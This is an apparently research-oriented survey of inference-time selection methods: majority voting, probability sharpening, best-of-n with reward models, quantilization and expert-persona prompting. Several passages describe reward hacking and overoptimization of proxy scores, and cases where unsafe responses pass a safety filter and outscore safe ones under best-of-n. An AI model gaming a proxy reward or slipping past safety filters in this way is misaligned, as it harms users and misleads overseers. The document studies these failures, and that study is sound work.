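In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) define the modal ceiling as the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Voting accuracy converges to this share as the number of samples grows. They measured the ceiling on samples released by other researchers and compared it with coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct.

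| Model and test | Samples per question | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Voting helped in all three cases. On MATH500, the model gave the correct answer more than half of the probability on only 20% of questions, so most of the vote's successes came from questions that the model usually got wrong. The correct answer could still win these votes because the wrong samples were split among different answers. But accuracy had almost stopped improving by 64 samples, and on 43% of questions the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote.

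How quickly a vote settles depends on how concentrated the answers are. Bay and Yearick measure this concentration with the effective number of answers, 1/Σ P(a)². It is about 3.5 for the close race above. Its median on MATH500 was about 13, although each question had 256 samples.

They also ask whether repeated samples are worth less than they appear to be because they resemble one another. If the correctness of any two attempts has correlation ρ, then n attempts carry as much information about average accuracy as

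n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Across a whole benchmark ρ was about 0.4 to 0.6, mainly because some questions are easy and others hard. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 attempts at one question were therefore worth about two independent observations. But when Bay and Yearick looked at repeated attempts at the same question, the correlation was only about 0.0007. The votes were practically independent. The vote failed because the distribution they came from had the wrong mode.

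### Backfire on hard questions

Wang and colleagues showed gains on tests where models already did fairly well. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small instruction-tuned models on the GPQA Diamond science questions, with 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7. Majority voting over the 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

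Both can be true because voting can't lower accuracy on a question below zero. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 10 points, while a model that is right 45% of the time and whose errors are scattered can gain up to 55. Bahuguna's backfire rate counts losses of any size, so it doesn't mean that voting made these models worse overall. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's, since random guessing would score 25%.

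Bahuguna reached 48.6% with Qwen by using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question. This figure is somewhat too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to pick the number of votes and to score the result. Without the key, none of the signals that Bahuguna examined came close to identifying the questions on which an operator should skip the vote.

Bahuguna used agreement among samples to decide when to hold a full vote. The method drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise held the full vote. Qwen scored 36.8% with this method and 36.9% when the full vote was always held. When at least 75% of all Qwen's votes agreed, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the winning answer was correct 28.6% of the time at that level of agreement, slightly less often than when the winner had under half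 of the vote (30.4%).

The average entropy of the model's token predictions failed because it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. A solution ran to about 600 tokens, and only one of them was the answer. The entropy of the answer token alone didn't help either. Even in samples that disagreed with the winning answer, the model favored the letter it chose over the next letter by a median of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of several hundred million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

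Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation that covered all these failures and now leaves the failure of agreement unexplained. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on it in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They took votes that a wrong answer had won and asked how much of the agreement would appear if the model had a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question and drew each answer from it independently. They estimated each preference from other votes on the same question, then simulated new votes.

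For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, and letting the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. The GPT-4.1 samples came from a different procedure, so the difference in results may not be due to the models.

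This fits the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured. Strong agreement is a sign that the model tends to give one particular answer, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong. The simulation can't show where this tendency comes from.

Newer models have a similar problem on a smaller share of questions. Bahuguna cites a 2026 paper by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. Of the errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 80% when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

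### Sharpening before the vote

Power sampling and voting each improve accuracy, but combining them can make the vote return a wrong answer. A vote depends on each answer's total probability across texts, and sharpening can change which total is largest because it acts on each text separately. In the example with three derivations of the correct answer, 12, raising every text's probability to the fourth power and rescaling cuts the probability of 12 from 45% to 16%. The probability of 15 rises from 30% to 84%, so the vote now returns 15.

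Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine comparisons. They drew eight samples per problem at temperature 1, keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. They compared counting the samples equally with weighting each by the cube of its probability, which estimates the vote under the distribution sharpened with α = 4. The tests cover olympiad-style mathematics (LiveAoPSBench), university physics (PHYSICS) and programming (BigCodeBench), and the scores are percentages.

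| Test | Model | One sample | Equal votes | Sharpened votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Ministral-3-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| PHYSICS | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| PHYSICS | Ministral-3-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |
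| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Ministral-3-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 |

In the setting that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, sharpening raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 43% to 46%. But it raised the probability of the most likely wrong answer by more, so the correct answer's typical lead of 13 percentage points became a deficit of 7.

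The damage may be this large partly because of the weighting. If two solutions differ by 2 nats in total log-probability, their weights differ by a factor of about 400, and long solutions can differ by much more than 2 nats. The most likely of the eight samples may then outvote the other seven, so that likelihood alone decides the answer. Eight new samples from the sharpened distribution might do better.

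Yang and colleagues also propose weighting each sample by its likelihood rank among the samples for the same problem. The weight stops rising near the top, so no single sample can dominate. This method beat equal votes in five of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost the other three by at most about a point. Apparently, voting can still work well with a little sharpening, as long as moderately likely solutions still influence the result.

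### Human consensus or the model's own errors

In chess, averaging over many players can cancel their independent mistakes. Majority voting instead samples one model many times, so the winning answer is a human consensus only if the model's answers are distributed like people's. This matters for Taylor's guarantee, which depends on the density ratio. If a model gives some answer 60% of the time but only 5% of people would, a vote that always selects it has a density ratio of about 1.7 relative to the model but 20 relative to people.

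Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared Llama and Qwen models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When a model chose a wrong letter, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When they scored each answer's text separately instead of asking for a letter, the figure was only 39% to 44%. The models' errors therefore overlap only partly with the students' errors. Students answered 60.5% of questions correctly on average, so a vote among them would probably have given the right answer to many of the questions the models got wrong.

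Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models simple questions about everyday events. Both did well when asked what happens to soup on a stove after someone turns the stove on, but often failed when the soup was on a table. People averaged 71% accuracy. The model that best matched them was gemma-4-12b, whose accuracy across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, at 90% and 87%, but matched the human pattern less well. Liu and colleagues found that larger models' mistakes resembled students' mistakes at least as much as smaller models' did. These findings are compatible because a model can make fewer mistakes than people do, and the mistakes it does make can still be typical of people.

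People and models also make some similar kinds of error on more abstract puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used ARC, in which solvers infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. For about half of the wrong answers, from both people and models, they found a small change to the correct rule that produced exactly that answer. Both groups tended to adopt rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. But a vote depends on the particular answers given, and similar kinds of error don't guarantee the same wrong answer to the same puzzle.

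Polling models from several companies adds less independence than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Bay and Yearick cite work by Kohli in which nine judge models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% have the same error whatever happens.

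Spiro also found that the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. The correlation is across five categories of question, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, it suggests that the models learned their shared errors from people.

### Answers that a program can't count

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Numbers, option letters and chess moves are easy to match, but eight sampled essays will usually all differ, so each gets one vote. Yang and colleagues list several substitutes for matching. CodeT compares generated programs by running them against generated tests. Universal Self-Consistency uses a language model to pick the response most consistent with the others. ModeX, the source of the BigCodeBench scores above, links similar responses in a graph and looks for the dominant response.

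Agreement seems no safer as a guide to the actions of multi-step agents than to exam answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the distinct action sequences in repeated runs of the same task, with 8,000 runs in total across four models. Consistent agents were more often correct overall. On hard tasks, however, the scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong, and the paper treats about 70% of those as real errors.

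The outcome also depends on which answers count as the same action. Suppose 45% of a model's recommendations are to sell some shares, split equally among three amounts, and 30% are to hold them. If each amount counts as a separate action, holding wins, with a density ratio of 3.3. If all sales count as one action, selling wins, with a ratio of 2.2. Coarse grouping could also combine a harmful plan with several harmless ones, so that votes for the harmless plans count toward the harmful one too.

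If the program then picks a random member of the winning group, no plan's probability rises by more than the group's density ratio, so the harmful plan stays as rare within the group as it was before. Universal Self-Consistency and ModeX instead choose a particular response, and the way they choose it can favor one plan over others in the same group. The number of samples is then the only general limit on the density ratio.

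## Choosing the best of n samples by a score

Best-of-n draws n samples from a model and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Of the common ways to run a language model, best-of-n comes closest to quantilization, because it samples from a model that imitates humans and ranks the samples by estimated usefulness.

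### The density ratio and KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an action only if that action is among the samples. Each sample is action a with probability P(a), so the probability that a appears among the n samples is at most n·P(a). So S(a) ≤ n·P(a) for any score, and the equivalent q is at least 1/n.

The whole distribution is easiest to describe by quantile. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores below an action, and suppose that scores never tie. The best of n samples falls below quantile u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability at each quantile:

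n·u^(n−1).

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, build their analysis on this density. It reaches its maximum, n, at the very top of the ranking. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, and the average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is smaller when there are ties or when some actions are common enough to be sampled more than once. The table compares best-of-16 with the quantilizer that has the same density ratio.

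| | Best of 16 | 1/16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Mean quantile | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Share of choices from the top sixteenth | 64% | 100% |

The quantilizer's higher mean quantile agrees with Taylor's result that quantilizing gains the most utility for a given density ratio. Best-of-16 multiplies an action's probability by the full factor of 16 only at the very top. The factor is 7.4 at the 95th percentile and 3.3 at the 90th, so 36% of its choices come from below the quantilizer's cut-off. When the two methods have the same KL divergence, best-of-16 has the higher mean quantile. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1.84 nats has a q of 0.16 and a mean quantile of 0.920.

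An operator can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 160 samples and returning a random one of the best ten. The density ratio is still at most 16, because 160 samples contain 160·P(a) copies of action a on average, and each copy that makes the top ten has a one in ten chance of being returned. The mean quantile rises to 0.966, but the method takes ten times as much computation.

In the trading example, the two methods give almost the same results. With profit as the score, best-of-16 crashes the market 1.59% of the time and earns 11.29 on average, while the 1/16-quantilizer crashes it 1.60% of the time and earns 11.44.

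### Carey's experiments with human demonstrations

For his three simulated tasks, Carey ranked whole episodes of human play by the proxy reward (the flawed reward given to the agent) and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. He therefore selected before training, whereas best-of-n selects after sampling.

| Task | Human episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reward-maximizing agent did |
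|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Minus one per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball |

As q fell, the quantilizers' proxy reward rose in the first two tasks but showed no clear trend in pinball. The pinball results therefore give little evidence about the trade-off between reward and risk, because stricter selection didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward. This may be due to a shortage of data, since a 0.01-quantilizer had about four pinball games to learn from, compared with 38 hopper episodes.

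The 0.01-quantilizer's clear win over imitation came in the hopper task, where people who leaned forward more also tended to do better. The proxy was therefore informative within the range of human behavior, although it failed badly when an agent pushed it further. This is the situation that suits a quantilizer. But the hopper program moved each joint by the average of the network's predictions instead of drawing a movement at random, so its success doesn't test Taylor's guarantee, which depends on randomness. (Carey's description of his methods also gives a smallest q of 0.125, while his results go down to 0.01.)

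### Why the true score rises and then falls

The standard early study for language models is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons. They then selected responses by a proxy's score and recorded the large model's score as the true one.

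The true score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain over the base model followed

gain = d·(A − B·d),

where A and B depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at d = A/B, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 2 nats, or n = 19, the whole gain would be gone by 8 nats, or n of about 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in a run up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

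Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true value. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If their variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real, so the true value keeps rising as n grows. It can fall only if these assumptions fail, for example because errors are especially large or common near the top of the ranking.

Suppose the score is misleading only for the 5% of actions it ranks highest. Those actions are worthless, and every other action's true value equals its quantile u. The table gives the average true value of the chosen action.

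| Rule | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1/n-quantilizer | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at n = 4, and from n = 14 onward it does worse than a single sample. The quantilizer does better than best-of-n at small n and worse at larger n, because it concentrates more on the top of the ranking. The best-of-n peak would move to about n = 10 if only the top 1% were worthless, and to about n = 100 if only the top 0.01% were. A safe n therefore depends on how far up the ranking the score can be trusted.

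Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true score can change direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### At what n harm appeared

Taylor's bound also limits how wrong the score can be about the chosen action. Let ε² be the score's average squared error over the base distribution. A squared error is never negative, so the bound applies to it as it would to a hidden cost, and the average squared error of the chosen action is at most nε². The average error is then at most

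ε·√n.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 allows an average error of 0.2 at n = 16 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 400. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a loss term of this form and proves that in bad cases the loss grows about this fast. In its experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models was less accurate at n = 8,192 than the base model on GSM8K, a test of elementary school mathematics. The other three reward models still improved accuracy at that n.

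A low average error gives little protection if the errors are among the highest-scoring responses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard responses that a safety filter rejects and then return the highest-scoring response left. The filter and the score can both be very accurate on average, but if one sample in a thousand is an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every safe one, drawing 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of returning such a response.

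Best-of-n can favor unsafe responses even if they don't outscore the safe ones on average, as long as they get extremely high scores more often. In a toy simulation, 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The errors in the score were five times as spread out for the unsafe group. Best-of-n returned an unsafe sample 2.3% of the time at n = 1 and 99.96% of the time at n = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

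Results with a real language model were much milder. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used a separate classifier to judge safety. When the reward model Beaver ranked the responses, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. When Skywork ranked them, it fell to 6.8%. Both used the same responses and filter, so the difference came from the ranking. The increase with Beaver was a factor of about 1.5, although the density ratio would have allowed unsafe responses to be chosen every time.

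Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made a score misleading by reversing its relation to the true score among the top-ranked of 60,000 responses. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, best-of-n fell about 10% behind a well-tuned softer method once n reached about 50. The n at which harm appeared varied from dozens to thousands, and with a good reward model harm might not appear at all in the range tested.

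### Limiting n and softening the choice

Stopping at the peak prevents the decline, but the operator has to know where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds it from a calibration set with both proxy and true scores. An operator could get the true scores from people or from a better but more expensive reward model. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the right n in practice, especially for each prompt separately.

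Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful amount of selection to the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, developers have M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. With a KL divergence of K, the gain can't exceed

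σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If pM is 50, the data become the limiting factor at 4.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 270. With ten times the data, this happens when n is about 2,700. A law of this shape was a very good fit to experiments with small Qwen3 reward models and a 70-billion-parameter judge. It describes a ceiling on the gain, but not how far quality falls if selection continues beyond it.

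The other remedy is to choose among the samples less greedily. Soft best-of-n picks sample i with probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is its score. It approaches plain sampling as β grows and best-of-n as β nears zero. If scores differ by at most R, the samples' weights differ by at most a factor of e^(R/β), so the density ratio is at most the smaller of e^(R/β) and n. With R/β = 2, no action becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as under plain sampling, even with a million samples.

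This limit is only useful if the range is narrow. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Q-Probe* that soft best-of-n approaches the exponential rule as the number of samples grows. In the trading example, that rule almost always crashed the market. Profits there ranged from 0 to 100, so with β = 1 only a small n gives any real protection.

Huang and colleagues use a rule that reacts less to extreme scores:

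S(a) = P(a)·max(0, (r(a) − s)/β),

where the cut-off s makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor is zero below the cut-off, as in a quantilizer, but then rises in a straight line with the score instead of staying flat. Its largest value is at most 1 + R/β. The rule is the best response to a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which orders distributions in the same way as the Rényi divergence of order 2. It therefore belongs between the exponential rule (order 1) and Taylor's quantilizer (order infinity).

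The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to the base model. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the softened rule could use up to that many.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, softened | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
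| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Softening prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and reduced performance only slightly with the better ones. But many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the softened results use the best β for each case, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

A softer choice can't remove harmful responses that are already common among the samples. Wachi and colleagues applied a version of this rule to their filtered responses, after limiting the scores to a fixed range. With Beaver, the unsafe share stayed closer to that of a random choice among the accepted responses. With Skywork at n = 256, the softer rule gave 8.7% unsafe responses, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n, because the ranking favored safe responses and the softer rule relied on it less.

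The chi-squared penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because it limits the average density ratio over the actions chosen, not the largest one. If 1% of the accepted responses are unsafe, a rule with an average ratio of 2 could return unsafe responses about 11% of the time, by the bound that Wachi and colleagues prove. A quantilizer with a maximum ratio of 2 could return them at most 2% of the time.

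### Rare actions under scoring and sharpening

Suppose people take an ordinary action 99.8% of the time, a brilliant one 0.1% of the time, and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. The table shows how often each rule takes the two rare actions.

| Rule | Brilliant action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Best of 100, accurate score | 9.5% | Almost never |
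| Best of 100, score that puts the harmful action first and the brilliant one second | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Best of 100, likelihood as the score | Almost never | Almost never |

Lowering the temperature makes both rare actions about a thousand times rarer. With n = 100, a score can make either one almost a hundred times more common, close to the limit of n, and a small mistake in the ranking is enough to include the harmful action. Best-of-n by likelihood draws as many samples as the other two versions but almost always returns the ordinary action. Drawing a hundred samples only makes the rare actions available, and the score determines whether best-of-n picks one.

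## Prompting for quality and expertise

Best-of-n needs many samples and a way to score them. A user can seek quality without either by prompting the model as if an expert were answering. If experts answer better than most people, a model that imitates people should then sample from the better human answers, much as a quantilizer does.

### How a prompt selects authors

The model never sees who wrote a text, but the text carries evidence about its author. For a faithful imitator, a prompt changes the mix of likely authors by Bayes' rule:

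P(author | prompt) = P(author) × P(prompt | author)/P(prompt).

The imitator then continues the text as those authors would, in proportion to their new shares. Suppose that the prompt is a heading that introduces an expert's answer, and that three kinds of people write about the subject. The figures are invented. The last column shows the quantilizer that ranks authors by skill and has the same density ratio as the prompt, about 37.

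| Author | Share of all texts | Chance of writing the heading | Share after the prompt | Share under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1% | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Competent amateur | 49% | 1% | 45% | 63% |
| Confident novice | 50% | 0.4% | 18% | 0% |

Both rules make experts 37 times as common. (Carey's measure, the probability of the prompt, would give a factor of 92, because it covers whole texts rather than kinds of author.) But the quantilizer excludes novices, while the prompt keeps any who might have written the heading. If the prompt also contained an opening paragraph that was equally strong evidence of expertise, and independent of the heading, the experts' share would rise to 97%. Adding praise to the heading would do less, since a novice who falsely claims to be an expert might as easily claim to be a world-class one.

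The prompt also ranks authors differently, by how likely they are to write that heading. Skill raises an author's share only to the extent that skilled authors are more likely to write it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictors of what gets written down, and points out that a user can condition them on observations but not on facts. For example, the user can condition on a page that calls its author an expert, but not on the author being one.

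What the model infers from an observation also depends on what it already knows. In one of their examples, the prompt includes a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

Finally, the model may identify the right author but lack that author's skill. A cardiologist's vocabulary is presumably easier to learn from text than a cardiologist's judgment, so a prompt can make the model sound like a cardiologist without giving it comparable judgment.

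### Skill and luck

Suppose performance is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and each standard normal. Performance then has a standard deviation of √2, and the top 1% of performances average 2.67 × √2 = 3.77. Skill and luck contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for half of that average, or 1.88. On a fresh attempt, the people behind these performances would average 1.88, because their skill carries over but their luck doesn't. The top 1% of people by skill would average 2.67.

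The wording of a prompt therefore matters. A perfect imitator writes a new essay with an average value of 1.88 if the prompt introduces the author as the winner of last year's essay contest, but 3.77 if it introduces the text as the winning essay, because the imitator then draws from winning essays. An essay drawn this way benefits from a writer's luck in having a good idea, since the idea is in the text, but not from luck in having a generous judge.

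This problem affects decision transformers, a 2021 design in which the user asks for a high return (total reward). In the trading example, conditioning an imitator on a top score gave exactly a quantilizer, but only because profit depended on the action alone.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what happens when chance plays a part. In their simplest example, the recorded agent chooses equally often among a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. Of the episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third contain this gamble. An agent that imitates them therefore averages

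2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17,

although the safe action would have guaranteed the return that the user asked for. More data doesn't help, because the agent is predicting those episodes correctly.

Asking an imitator for a higher payoff can lower its average payoff. Suppose half of all people take a job that pays 10, and the other half buy a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying 100. An imitator that is asked for 100 always buys the ticket and earns 1 on average. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks actions by expected earnings always takes the job and earns 10.

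Taylor's limit on hidden harm survives, however, because

P(action | target)/P(action) = P(target | action)/P(target) ≤ 1/P(target).

Here the limit is 200, and the ticket has become only twice as likely. Because of chance, the promised gain in utility disappears, but the cost bound still holds.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an imitator reliably reaches a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged:

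P(next state | history, outcome) = P(next state | history).

A lottery win fails this test because the ticket always wins in the episodes that reach the target. The proposed remedy, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing the group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return, so a user asks for an expected return instead of a lucky one.

On a scale where the best possible average is 1, return-conditioned agents scored −0.02 at gambling, 0.80 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. Paster and colleagues say earlier tests mostly hid the flaw because they used environments with little or no randomness. The theorem already assumes unlimited data, so it applies to larger models too. Return-conditioned agents still need labels that separate skill from luck, or a task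 in which luck hardly matters.

### Expert roles in language models

Giving a model a role is the most common way to ask for expertise. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from family members to software engineers, on open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. No role did significantly better than giving no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

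Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results improved accuracy, but none of the automatic methods tested could reliably find that role in advance. We would expect this if most of the winning roles won by chance.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat better results on a larger set of tasks. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the role named a fairly specific field, and got worse on none. With very narrow experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

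They also gave models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, and found that performance dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. This is hard to explain if a prompt only selects which authors the model imitates, because liking green isn't evidence that someone is bad at algebra. Part of a prompt's effect apparently comes from disrupting the model.

Results also depend on whether the task tests knowledge or presentation. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short description and 66.3% with a long one. One model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematics expert. On open-ended tasks, roles improved scores for writing and extracting information.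 With the role of a safety monitor, a model refused 70.9% of attempts to bypass its safety training, up from 53.2%.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found that expert roles made a model's answers sound more expert but not more accurate. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model graded the answers out of five. The most carefully chosen roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy hardly changed (4.05 to 4.01).

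The most recent test, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models. It uses tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and compares answers to the same task with and without that role. A program checked exact instructions, such as word limits, and a language model graded everything else against checklists. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale.

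| Model | Expert depth | Factual correctness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

All the models became much worse at following instructions, and one example suggests a reason. When asked to write a guideline on heart failure without using commas, the model in the role of a cardiologist added an invented reference and broke a formatting rule. Medical guidelines usually contain references and commas, so a model that writes more like an expert may add both. Ji and colleagues also stress an increase in unsupported details, but those changes are small, and two of the eight models improved slightly.

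The gains in correctness for GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen model count against the view that roles only affect style, although the graders didn't look anything up. The overall evidence from factual tests still suggests that roles have small effects. Ji and colleagues cite studies that found the effects on accuracy small or hard to predict, including a 2025 Wharton report by Basil and colleagues.

Developers had tuned all these models to follow instructions, so the experiments are an imperfect test of how a pure imitator would respond.

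### Ratings as prompts in chess

Chess is a cleaner test because ratings measure skill over many games, so luck mostly averages out. The imitator Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, receives both players' ratings before the first move. Several versions of it and a rival program played 7,483 games against 2,412 people online. The table shows how strongly three versions of Allie played.

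| Version | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled moves, rating set to match the opponent | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most likely moves, rating always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Rating set to match, with extra search | 1196 | 2528 |

The label worked well for weak players. With a label of 2500, the model played about 360 points below that rating, even though the training games included players of that strength. Always choosing the most likely move closed only a third of the gap. Another version closed the gap by exploring possible continuations before moving, and by spending longer on positions where it predicted that a person would. Its evaluations of positions also came from human games, so the label apparently couldn't supply the calculation that strong players do.

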